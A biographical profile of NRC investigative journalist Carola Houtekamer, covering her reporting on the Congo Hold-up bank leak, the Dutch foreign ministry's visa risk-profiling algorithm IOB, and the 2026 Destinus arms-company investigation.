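# Carola Houtekamer, investigative journalist at NRC

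## Training, early career and finance reporting at NRC

Carola Houtekamer is an investigative journalist at NRC, a Dutch national daily newspaper formerly called NRC Handelsblad. The paper descends from two older ones, the Algemeen Handelsblad of 1828 and the Nieuwe Rotterdamsche Courant of 1844, and takes its initials from the second. An undated conference profile of its deputy editor, WAN-IFRA's *Elske Schouten*, calls NRC a quality newspaper that publishes digitally first, and gives it 22 foreign correspondents. (WAN-IFRA is the world association of news publishers.)

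Houtekamer was reporting for NRC by late 2021, when she worked on an international investigation into a bank in the Democratic Republic of Congo. She was still publishing investigations there in 2026. *Yeşilgöz wil niet ingaan op NRC-onthullingen over Nederlandse wapenfabrikant Destinus* (Helt, 2026), an article in the Dutch trade magazine Villamedia, credited her and her colleague Esther Rosenberg with NRC's research into the arms manufacturer Destinus. Her education, her first work as a journalist, the year she joined NRC, the desks she has worked on and when she moved to investigative reporting are all unconfirmed.

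### Investigative reporting at NRC

NRC sometimes takes reporters off other work for months so that they can pursue a single subject. The clearest example is in *Juryrapport 2021*, the jury report for De Loep, the annual prize of the Dutch-Flemish association of investigative journalists (VVOJ). The jury noted that three reporters had been given a year to investigate unlawful monitoring of citizens by the NCTV, the Dutch counterterrorism coordinator. The three included Rosenberg but not Houtekamer. The jury thought the time mattered, but added that reporters still needed the skill to get that far into a closed subject.

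Smaller newsrooms can't easily afford that kind of freedom. An earlier jury asked in VVOJ's *Juryrapport Loep 2019* (2020) whether the investigative teams of large media had an unfair advantage over freelancers and people working alone. It found that the disadvantage was real, but that freelancers had still reached that year's shortlist. NRC was among the outlets the jury had in mind. By VVOJ's count, NRC received 12 nominations in the five years to 2021, while the next paper, Trouw, received eight.

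Some of NRC's investigations are joint projects with broadcasters. The 2019 jury nominated two of these, one with the current affairs programme Nieuwsuur on Islamic education and one with the public broadcaster NOS on a Dutch air strike in Iraq that killed at least seventy civilians. The air strike investigation won its category, and the jury said cooperation between the two newsrooms had added real value. Neither jury said how many reporters NRC keeps permanently on investigative work.

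For cross-border stories, NRC also belongs to European Investigative Collaborations (EIC), a network of newsrooms that includes Mediapart in France, Der Spiegel in Germany and De Standaard in Belgium. Its coordinator, who co-founded it in mid-2015, calls it a "network by agreement" between media organisations in his biography for the 2026 Dataharvest conference. EIC lists banks, finance and corporate corruption among its subjects, and Houtekamer came to work on the Congolese bank through the network.

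### Congo Hold-up

Apart from Destinus, Congo Hold-up is the only investigation of a bank or company with a confirmed Houtekamer byline. It began with a leak from BGFIBank, a banking group based in Gabon. Mediapart and the Platform to Protect Whistleblowers in Africa (PPLAAF), a non-governmental organisation, obtained more than three million documents covering millions of transactions and shared them with EIC. According to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, investigators from 19 media houses in 18 countries then examined the documents with five non-governmental organisations.

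EIC's *Congo Hold-up* credits Houtekamer and Jeroen Wester as the reporters for NRC. The VVOJ jury treated them and three De Standaard reporters as one team. According to the jury, the five reported on corruption in Congo and on how Dutch companies and a popular, wealthy Belgian had made a lot of money there.

The story centred on Joseph Kabila, president of Congo from 2001 to 2019. BGFIBank had opened a Congolese subsidiary in 2010, and the reporters alleged that Kabila controlled it through relatives and political allies. According to a later briefing, ACDC and PPLAAF's *Inside the Congo Hold-Up* (2025), his network allegedly took large sums from government institutions' accounts and received suspected bribes. It then allegedly moved the money through a web of other accounts belonging to connected individuals and their private companies.

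According to the BBC's *DR Congo data leak*, millions of dollars went into accounts held at the Congolese subsidiary by companies belonging to Kabila's allies, and people then withdrew millions in cash. Bank records can show a cash withdrawal but not who ended up with the money, and the BBC left open who had benefited.

Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that Kabila, his family and close associates allegedly embezzled at least $138 million between 2013 and 2018. Part of this was allegedly United Nations money meant for Congolese soldiers who had served as peacekeepers in the Central African Republic. The documents also contained evidence of fraud and bribery in Congo's multibillion-dollar 2008 agreement with two Chinese state-owned mining companies.

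Kabila called the reports "unfounded accusations". Sicomines, the joint venture that came out of the Chinese agreement, also denied the allegations. The Congolese state mining company Gécamines had not responded by early December 2021. In a statement on 24 November 2021, the bank BGFI deplored the leak and questioned whether the documents were authentic, but it also condemned any unlawful or unethical acts that might have taken place.

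A misreading is less likely because so many newsrooms read the same files, but they all worked from one leak, so their agreement can't by itself settle the bank's point about authenticity. Jules Alingete, head of Congo's state finance inspectorate, took the reporters' side, telling the Mail & Guardian, "For me, BGFI is a mafia bank." He knew the country's public finances, but Félix Tshisekedi, who succeeded Kabila as president, had appointed him, so he was hardly a neutral witness.

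Much less is known about the Dutch side of the story, which was NRC's focus. The VVOJ jury did not name the Dutch companies, and the companies' replies and any legal consequences for them are unconfirmed. The jury called the reporting thorough and nominated Houtekamer, Wester and their three Flemish colleagues for De Loep.

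## Reporting on the tax authority and the visa algorithm

In April 2023, Houtekamer co-wrote an investigation of an algorithm that the Dutch foreign ministry used to sort visa applications by risk. The Dutch public already knew about risk scoring from the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Tax Administration (the Belastingdienst) wrongly treated parents as fraudsters. Other reporters exposed that scandal, and it is unconfirmed whether Houtekamer wrote about it.

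### The childcare benefits scandal

The Tax Administration collected taxes and paid out benefits, including a childcare allowance. According to Dutch News' *NL uses potentially biased algorithm for visa applications* (2023), the agency unjustly labelled thousands of parents fraudsters between 2004 and 2019 and treated dual nationality as a possible sign of fraud. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) put the number of parents and caregivers in the tens of thousands. Most came from low-income families, and ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

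Two of the Tax Administration's tools are easily confused. The FSV (Fraude Signalering Voorziening) was a register of people and businesses suspected of fraud. The risk classification model was software that scored benefit applications on how likely they were to contain fraud or mistakes, so it could flag a parent whom no official had ever suspected.

The Tax Administration developed the model in 2013 for housing and childcare benefits. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring applications by hand as they had time for and decided whether each applicant was entitled to the money. The magazine LINDA. reported that a low income had counted as a risk factor at various times from at least March 2016, while a higher income lowered the score. The benefits department had confirmed this to the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws. The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021)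 told parliament that the model had not been used since July 2020.

The FSV also caused a political row. In February 2021 two junior finance ministers wrote to parliament about how people would learn that they were in the register, how it had affected them and with whom officials had shared the information (Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën*, 2021). The MP Pieter Omtzigt later requested a debate on the register in the lower house, the Tweede Kamer, and opened it by calling the affair a low point for the Dutch rule of law, according to the transcript (Tweede Kamer's *Rapport Fraude Signalering Voorziening van de Belastingdienst*).

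Pieter Klein of RTL Nieuws and Jan Kleinnijenhuis of Trouw were among the reporters who exposed the benefits scandal, and they won the 2020 Tegel for investigative journalism for it (Veerkamp, 2020, *Dit zijn de winnaars van De Tegels*). In July 2020, their newsrooms also reported the next big tax story, about a secret operation called Project 1043. Dutch News' *Tax office accused of heavy-handed approach to suspected income tax fraud* (2020) described excessive checks and penalties on the income tax returns of tens of thousands of people. MPs who questioned the government about it that month cited RTL Nieuws and Trouw as their sources (Tweede Kamer, 2020).

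Houtekamer has no confirmed byline on any story about the Tax Administration, either alone or with Merijn Rengers, a journalist who worked with her on the visa investigation.

### The visa investigation

Lighthouse Reports, a journalism collective, published *Ethnic Profiling* on 24 April 2023 as part of a joint investigation with NRC. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders and their risks* (2024) lists eight authors for it in its bibliography, with Houtekamer second and Rengers third. NRC had published its own article a day earlier, under a headline beginning "Pas op met deze visumaanvraag" ("Be careful with this visa application"). The byline on NRC's article and what each of the eight contributed are unconfirmed, so Houtekamer's credit is for the joint investigation as a whole. It is the only confirmed story she shares with Rengers.

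The reporters had sources inside the ministry and leaked documents, some of which Lighthouse Reports obtained in February 2023. The documents were about a system named Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen (IOB), roughly "information-supported decision-making". The ministry had used it since 2015 on applications for short-stay visas, which allow visits to the Schengen area, a group of European countries that have dropped checks at their shared borders, for up to ninety days. Lighthouse found that IOB had profiled millions of applicants using variables such as nationality, gender and age. It moved those it scored as high risk to an "intensive track", where they could face extensive investigation and months of delay.

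The findings were awkward for the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, who had promised reform in 2022 after a report commissioned by his ministry found structural racism in its internal culture. According to the leaked documents, officials were warning about IOB at the same time. The reporters also traced how the ministry had turned to profiling during a larger drive to cut costs.

### How IOB sorted applicants

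Hoekstra explained the system in answers to MPs on 7 June 2023, which the Tweede Kamer (2023) published. IOB was not a self-learning algorithm. Civil servants had written its rules, which formed a decision tree of simple "if-then" steps, and each month the system applied these to current data and produced about 1,100 profiles. A profile described a group of applicants and could draw on seven characteristics:

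- nationality
- age group
- gender
- marital status
- occupation
- main purpose of the trip
- place of application

Every profile needed at least three of the seven and had to combine personal details with details of the application. Hoekstra said that this ruled out a profile based on nationality alone and that the ministry did not use ethnicity.

The profiles Lighthouse found included one for Surinamese men aged 26 to 40 who applied in Paramaribo, the capital of Suriname, and one for unmarried Nepalese men of about 35 to 40 who wanted a tourist visa. Both fit Hoekstra's rule. Three of the four characteristics in the Surinamese profile are personal, so the rule did little to limit the weight of nationality, gender and age. Hoekstra objected that the NRC article had left out other information the system used, but he did not dispute that it used these three.

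Besides using profiles, IOB searched the ministry's database for the applicant, the employer and the sponsor (the person in the Netherlands who vouches for the visitor). The search could find an earlier visa application, or a report from another agency that somebody had asked for asylum after arriving on a visa or had stayed illegally. The system combined the results with any matching profile and advised a fast, regular or intensive track. An official then examined the application and decided.

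Hoekstra stressed that the vast majority of the profiles were favourable and only a small part were risk profiles. This makes the system sound milder than the reporting did, but the objection about nationality still applies, because a favourable profile can also use nationality, and applicants from other countries then miss out on its benefits.

### The internal warning and the ministry's defence

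Long before the story came out, the ministry's data protection officer, whose job was to check that it used personal data lawfully, wrote a memo advising it to stop profiling visa applicants at once. Privacy Management Partners, a consultancy the ministry hired for a second opinion, dates the memo to 12 March 2021. The officer objected, among other things, to the legal basis for the profiling. Lighthouse reported that the officer raised objections again from mid-2022, calling the system potentially discriminatory, and that Hoekstra seemed to have put off a decision.

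Hoekstra told MPs that he had taken the criticism very seriously. An outside legal consultancy had advised on IOB since 2015 and found no breach of privacy law, and the data protection officer at the time had agreed. After the later officer objected, the ministry consulted Privacy Management Partners, which concluded in 2022 that the ministry had given adequate and relevant arguments for using the system but needed to tell applicants more clearly how it would use their data. The ministry then rewrote its factsheet.

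The ministry also consulted the state's lawyer, the Landsadvocaat. According to Hoekstra, the experts concluded that the law allowed the ministry to use nationality, that weighty public interests and an obligation under international law made this necessary, and that distinguishing between nationalities when assessing a visa application was proportionate and therefore not discrimination. A legal specialist at the justice ministry agreed.

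The cabinet later supported this defence with a ruling by the Court of Appeal in The Hague from 14 February 2023, which it cited in answers published by the Tweede Kamer. The cabinet interpreted the ruling as saying that distinguishing by nationality in a risk assessment is not in itself discrimination, provided that nationality is relevant to making the right visa decision.

That is a serious legal case, though the ministry had commissioned most of the advice itself. The case also depends on nationality being a useful guide to individual applications, which is a question of fact that a legal opinion can't settle. MPs asked whether the ministry had used either of two Dutch tools for assessing discrimination and human rights risks in algorithms. It had used neither. Both appeared after IOB was introduced, which explains why they weren't used at the start, but not why the ministry hadn't used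 them since.

### What the refusal figures can show

According to ministry figures in the investigation, as of March 2023 officials refused 33% of applications in the intensive track and 3.5% of those in the normal, low-risk track. The refusal rate was about nine times as high in the intensive track.

The profiles may have caused some of the extra refusals, but the same gap would appear if IOB had been good at picking out applications that officials would have refused anyway. Separating the two effects would require knowing how often officials would have refused the intensive-track applicants if they had handled them normally. The March 2023 figures are compatible with any rate from 3.5%, which would mean the track accounts for 295 of the 330 refusals, to 33%, which would mean it made no difference.

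The comparison also mixes applicants who were in the intensive track because of their own record, such as an earlier illegal stay, with applicants who were there because they matched a group profile. A high refusal rate among the first does not show whether the profiles were fair to the second.

The profiles could predict refusals accurately and still not be neutral, because the ministry built them partly from past applications. If officials had been too strict with applicants of some nationality, that group's refusal rate would be high, and a profile based on those refusals could then predict more refusals correctly.

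IOB flagged 5.5% of Surinamese applications in 2017 and 17.4% in 2022, according to Computable's *Minister Hoekstra op matje bij AP om algoritme* (2023). Hoekstra said the increase was mainly because many Surinamese applicants sent in incomplete files. NRC pointed to the algorithm. Both could be right, since incomplete files lead to refusals, and refusals may then feed into the profiles. In that case, an applicant with a complete file could still end up in the intensive track because other people's files were incomplete. Still, most Surinamese applications in 2022 were not flagged, which supports Hoekstra's statement that applying in Paramaribo did not automatically produce a high risk score.

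MPs raised a similar point about Syrian applicants. Officials had refused 55% of them, compared with 13% of applicants overall, and the MPs asked what part IOB had played. Hoekstra said IOB had no influence, because officials could refuse a visa only on the grounds in the EU Visa Code and the track was not one of them. But an official who examines an application more closely is also more likely to find one of those grounds.

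Further government answers, published by the Tweede Kamer in 2024, included some direct evidence. In a test with 42 decision staff, the track label had no effect on their decisions. The refusal rate in the intensive track had also fallen, from almost 56% in 2017 to about 33%. The government rejected a suggestion from a body abbreviated as RIG that staff might be showing confirmation bias by looking for reasons to agree with the system's advice. It said that final decisions often differed from what the track might suggest, so staff weren't following it blindly.

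The test is the best evidence for the ministry's side because it examined the label directly. But with only 42 participants, it could easily have missed a small effect, and it did not show how extra investigation affects an application. The falling refusal rate is weaker evidence, because sending more low-risk people to the intensive track would lower the rate there even if officials decided every case exactly as before. Officials approved about two thirds of intensive-track applications, so they were not blindly following the label, but it could still have changed their decision in some close cases.

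The delay mattered to applicants as well as the outcome. NRC and Lighthouse interviewed Saadia Ourhris, a Moroccan-Dutch mother whose relative had repeatedly been refused a visa to visit her. Lighthouse called these rejections "automated", but the ministry says an official decides every case. Her story shows how repeated refusals affected one family, but not whether IOB caused them.

### After publication

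Politicians responded quickly. The MP Kati Piri called the profiling "downright shocking", and on 1 May two MPs from the liberal party D66 sent Hoekstra 18 questions about the NRC article. On 9 May, MPs asked him in the chamber to address unequal treatment by the algorithm, prompted by NRC's article, according to an internal note of the foreign ministry, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken. Two days later the foreign affairs committee requested a letter about the visa problems that NRC had described. Two parties had already compiled their own dossier of visa complaints. Hoekstra's reply, Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2023), followed on 26 October, after the committee had sent a reminder.

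*Privacy watchdog summons for foreign minister over visa profiling* (Dutch News, 2023) reported that the privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), had also summoned Hoekstra to explain the system in person. "That is not an invitation he can refuse," a spokesman said. The AP already knew of the criticism by the data protection officer, whom Dutch News named as Niels Westerlaken, and had spoken with him several times. Hoekstra told parliament that the AP had requested information about the legal basis, necessity and proportionality of the data processing, and had asked further questions on 9 May. In June he confirmed that the AP had not examined IOB itself.

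One change followed the MPs' questions. IOB was not yet in the government's public register of algorithms, and Hoekstra promised to add it by 1 January 2024. The ministry published the entry in 2023, according to an internal memo (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2025).

The Algorithm Register's entry *Information Supported Decision*, last changed on 11 March 2025, lists IOB as "in use". The ministry describes the system's impact as minimal because, it says, the advice is never a ground for refusing a visa, but this description leaves out the delays. The ministry also says it compares officials' decisions with the system's advice to check that they don't follow it automatically. Outsiders can't easily verify much of this, since neither the code nor the data protection assessment is public. The entry lists the human rights assessment as done in one place and as still to come in another.

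In a 2025 letter, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken told parliament that a search of all its departments had found no high-risk AI and one "impactful" algorithm, which met all legal requirements. This was the ministry's own judgement. It is unconfirmed whether the AP ever reached a verdict on IOB, or whether the system changed after March 2025.

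## The Destinus investigation, prizes and present role

Houtekamer's most recent confirmed story appeared in NRC on 19 November 2026. She and Esther Rosenberg reported that employees of Destinus, a Dutch arms manufacturer, had taken part in the war in Ukraine so that the company could sell its drones as "battlefield proven". Destinus's chief executive, Mikhail Kokorich, confirmed an important part of the story to the paper. Eleven days later the public prosecution service said it was looking at whether Destinus had committed any offences.

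Besides the two reporters, Helt lists ten colleagues who did the editing, photographs, design and illustrations. It is the only story that Houtekamer and Rosenberg are confirmed to have written together, and how they divided the reporting is unconfirmed.

### The company

Destinus, a drone and missile maker based in Hengelo, in the east of the Netherlands, became a Dutch company only recently. In March 2025, DutchNews.nl's *Destinus to work with VDL on drone production* (2025) still called it Swiss, although it already had a site in Hengelo. By then it had taken over the inventory of a bankrupt Dutch drone maker and was planning to build jet-powered drones with the Dutch industrial group VDL. It also said it was in talks with the defence ministry about supplying the armed forces.

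By the time NRC published its investigation, the Dutch state had placed orders with Destinus worth hundreds of millions of euros, according to Hart van Nederland's *Nederlands wapenbedrijf betrokken bij strijd Oekraïne, experts waarschuwen voor gevolgen* (2026). The government had also arranged the export papers for the drones that Destinus staff used against Russian drones. Jennings reports in *Netherlands launches naval C-UAS programme* that the ministry and the company agreed in August 2026 to develop a defence for navy ships against cheap drones, based on the company's Hornet B2 interceptor.

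Destinus had other partners too. *Destinus enters collaborations targeting drones and missiles* (Dolman, 2026) reported a missile joint venture with the German arms maker Rheinmetall. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2026) announced plans to join Destinus in producing radar seekers, which help interceptors find and follow their targets. Ministers therefore had to respond to NRC's allegations about a company that the state was buying from and developing weapons with.

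### What NRC found

Houtekamer and Rosenberg drew on more than 40 people, including current and former employees, investors and advisers, and on internal documents, messages and video. Gore-Langton (2026) summarised their findings in English in *Dutch arms maker’s staff hunted Russian drones in Ukraine*. From autumn 2024, a Destinus team in Ukraine tested the Hornet, a drone that brings down other drones, against Russia's Shahed attack drones. The company shipped the Hornets from the Netherlands. Hart van Nederland adds that staff worked day and night to find and fight the Shaheds and helped Ukrainian soldiers launch attack drones towards Russia.

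Kokorich told NRC that employees had launched and operated test drones against Shaheds, so the central claim about the interceptors doesn't depend on anonymous sources. He added that the drones carried no live explosives and that Ukrainian soldiers had directed the work. He did not confirm the more serious allegation, which concerns the attack drones.

According to the internal messages, the Hornets crashed repeatedly, and the team nearly lost one over a village. When the Ukrainian army asked whether the drone was ready, the team on the ground said it was not ready for combat missions, but a team leader in Spain pushed for it to fly anyway. Kokorich said that he did not recognise NRC's descriptions of chaotic factories, drones in poor condition and a start-up mentality, and that safety was "of the utmost importance". The messages are probably better evidence about the crashes than his denial,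 since employees wrote them at the time and for each other.

NRC also described an episode from June 2023, before Destinus moved its military business to the Netherlands. According to *NRC* (2026), a summary of the investigation by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, a Ukrainian unit had invited Destinus employees to the front near Kharkiv to test the company's first attack drones. The drones carried explosives, and their target was a military airfield near the Russian city of Voronezh, 180 kilometres across the border. On the morning of 9 June a drone hit an apartment block in Voronezh instead, and flying glass injured three people.

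Employees passed around footage of the strike and suspected that the drone was theirs. Their suspicion is some evidence, because they knew what they had launched and where they had aimed it, but it remains unconfirmed whose drone hit the building.

### What "battlefield proven" is worth

"Battlefield proven" is a sales term. Buyers of an interceptor want to know whether it can catch an enemy drone at night, in bad weather and while its signals are being jammed. A test range can reproduce only some of these conditions, so a record in war makes the purchase look less risky. A young company gains the most from such a record because it has few earlier customers to point to. How much the label added to Destinus's sales is unconfirmed.

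According to Kommersant's summary, the company kept testing after the Voronezh strike. Staff took the strike as confirmation that the drone worked, and the drone received the "battlefield proven" label. Buyers can learn little from that label about how well a weapon worked. If the drone was the company's, it had flown a long way into Russia and exploded, but it had also missed a military airfield and hit people's homes.

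At an arms fair in Rotterdam on the day of publication, the broadcaster BNR asked defence minister Dilan Yeşilgöz about battlefield testing. She said weapons did not necessarily need it and that it was "much better" to have tested them in an exercise.

### When a civilian takes part in hostilities

The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Even a weapons company's employees are normally civilians. The legal question was therefore whether the Destinus team had only helped Ukrainian soldiers use a product or had done some of the fighting themselves.

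The ministry would not discuss Destinus, citing security, but gave NRC a general rule. According to Dagblad010's *Yeşilgöz wil niet ingaan op NRC-onthullingen over Destinus* (2026), it said that using a weapon system against a party to an armed conflict is direct participation in hostilities, and that general instruction on how a system works is not. In Gore-Langton's account, the ministry counted launching or operating a weapon system as direct participation, and Kokorich had said his employees did both.

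The enemy may lawfully target civilians who cross the line. The ministry pointed out that people outside the armed forces, unlike soldiers, also have no legal authority to fight, so the authorities can prosecute their use of force as a violent crime.

Kokorich's point that Ukrainian soldiers directed the work is a weak defence under this rule, because taking orders from soldiers does not make someone a member of the armed forces. Jessica Dorsey, who lectures in international law at Utrecht University, told NRC that the Ukrainian army's consent did not affect whether employees could become targets. Liesbeth Zegveld, a professor of the law of war, said that employees could also face prosecution.

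The lack of live explosives is a stronger argument, but it isn't conclusive either, because an interceptor can bring down another drone by flying into it. A flight that only followed a Shahed to test the Hornet's sensors would be easier to defend than an attempt to ram one. The number of flights of each kind is unconfirmed, as is whether a Hornet operated by Destinus staff ever brought down a Shahed.

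Under the rule as the ministry stated it, using a weapon against a party to the conflict is direct participation, with no exception for air defence. The rule therefore covers intercepting a Shahed that could be on its way to a Ukrainian city as well as launching an explosive drone at Russia, despite the large moral difference between them.

The experts also warned NRC that the company's activities could endanger Ukrainian civilians and the Netherlands. The Netherlands is formally not at war, but Zegveld argued that a country can "muddle" its way into a war by backing companies that join in the fighting.

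### The government's response

On 19 November, Yeşilgöz refused to discuss the findings. She told BNR that the Netherlands helped Ukraine in line with the laws of war and that the government would not comment on anything else.

Her junior minister, Derk Boswijk, said a little more that day in EenVandaag's *Medewerkers Nederlandse wapenfabrikant vochten mogelijk mee in oorlog Oekraïne* (2026). He called it logical for companies to be involved in testing weapons and said working in Ukraine was their own decision. He distinguished testing from acts of war, which he said were for states and their armed forces. But on NRC's account, the Hornet flights were both, because the team was testing a product by using it against an enemy's drones.

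Wimar Bolhuis, an MP for the left-wing party PRO, called the findings "worrying" and asked the ministry how Destinus had tested the drones and obtained its export licences. Laurens Dassen, the leader of Volt, called for an investigation. NRC had also reported that the Netherlands asked few questions about the company's activities. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, replied that Dutch export controls were very careful, according to Drimble's *Exportcontrole is zorgvuldig, zegt Sjoerdsma na bericht Destinus* (2026).

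By 24 November Yeşilgöz was willing to talk about the case. She said there were no indications that Destinus employees had taken part in combat, according to The Hague Insider's *Defence Minister Yeşilgöz* (2026). In a parliamentary debate she said the employees had only given instructions, according to IO+'s *Prosecutors investigate possible crimes by Destinus* (2026). She based this on a conversation with Destinus. She said she would not investigate the matter herself and that the prosecution service was the right body to do so.

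This is hard to reconcile with what Kokorich had told NRC. If employees launched and operated interceptors, they did more than give instructions, and her own ministry had said that this difference was decisive. Perhaps Destinus told her something that would change this conclusion, but she had no independent account to check it against.

Three MPs from D66, Sjoerdsma's own party, pressed her on this in *Destinus*, a set of written questions dated 30 November (Jagtenberg, Bamenga and Belhirch, 2026). They asked what her statement and her confidence in the company were based on, what contacts the cabinet had had with Destinus since NRC's revelations, and what had come of those contacts.

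### The prosecution service and Russia

The prosecution service confirmed the same day that it was looking at the case, after reports by NRC and the regional broadcaster RTV Oost. A spokesman quoted in Nieuws.nl's *OM zoekt uit of wapenfabrikant Destinus wetten heeft overtreden* (2026) said that several parts of the service were looking at it, but that there was no criminal investigation at that point and they had yet to decide whether there were grounds for one. Some headlines overstated this, including one from IO+, which wrote that prosecutors were "investigating" Destinus.

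Destinus denies breaking Dutch law or taking an active part in the conflict (Darroch, 2026, *Prosecutors probe if Destinus drone strikes in Ukraine broke law*). As of 1 December 2026, prosecutors had not announced a decision.

Russia also reacted, both to the investigation and to an earlier announcement by Destinus. On 17 November, two days before NRC published its story, Destinus had announced that Ukraine had used the company's missiles in an attack on the bridge between Russia and occupied Crimea. The Russian embassy in The Hague asked in response whether the Netherlands was joining the conflict. After NRC's story, the embassy added that civilians who take part in fighting become legitimate targets. The following week a mural of flying missiles appeared on the Dutch embassy in Moscow, with the words "flowers of Dutch diplomacy".

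Some coverage conflated the two stories. EenVandaag wrote that, according to NRC, employees had played an active role in the attack on the bridge. Other accounts of the investigation describe the interceptor flights and attack drone launches, and the company claimed to have supplied the missiles for the bridge attack.

### Present role

Houtekamer was still reporting for NRC in November 2026. Her exact job title and any fixed beat are unconfirmed. It is also unconfirmed whether she or Rosenberg wrote NRC's 30 November follow-up on the prosecution service.

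### Prizes

Houtekamer has one confirmed prize nomination, for Congo Hold-up in the 2021 edition of De Loep. She shared it with Jeroen Wester and three De Standaard reporters. The category and result are unconfirmed.

Houtekamer has no confirmed win or nomination for De Tegel, the other leading Dutch journalism award. Neither the visa investigation nor the Destinus story has a confirmed nomination for either award.
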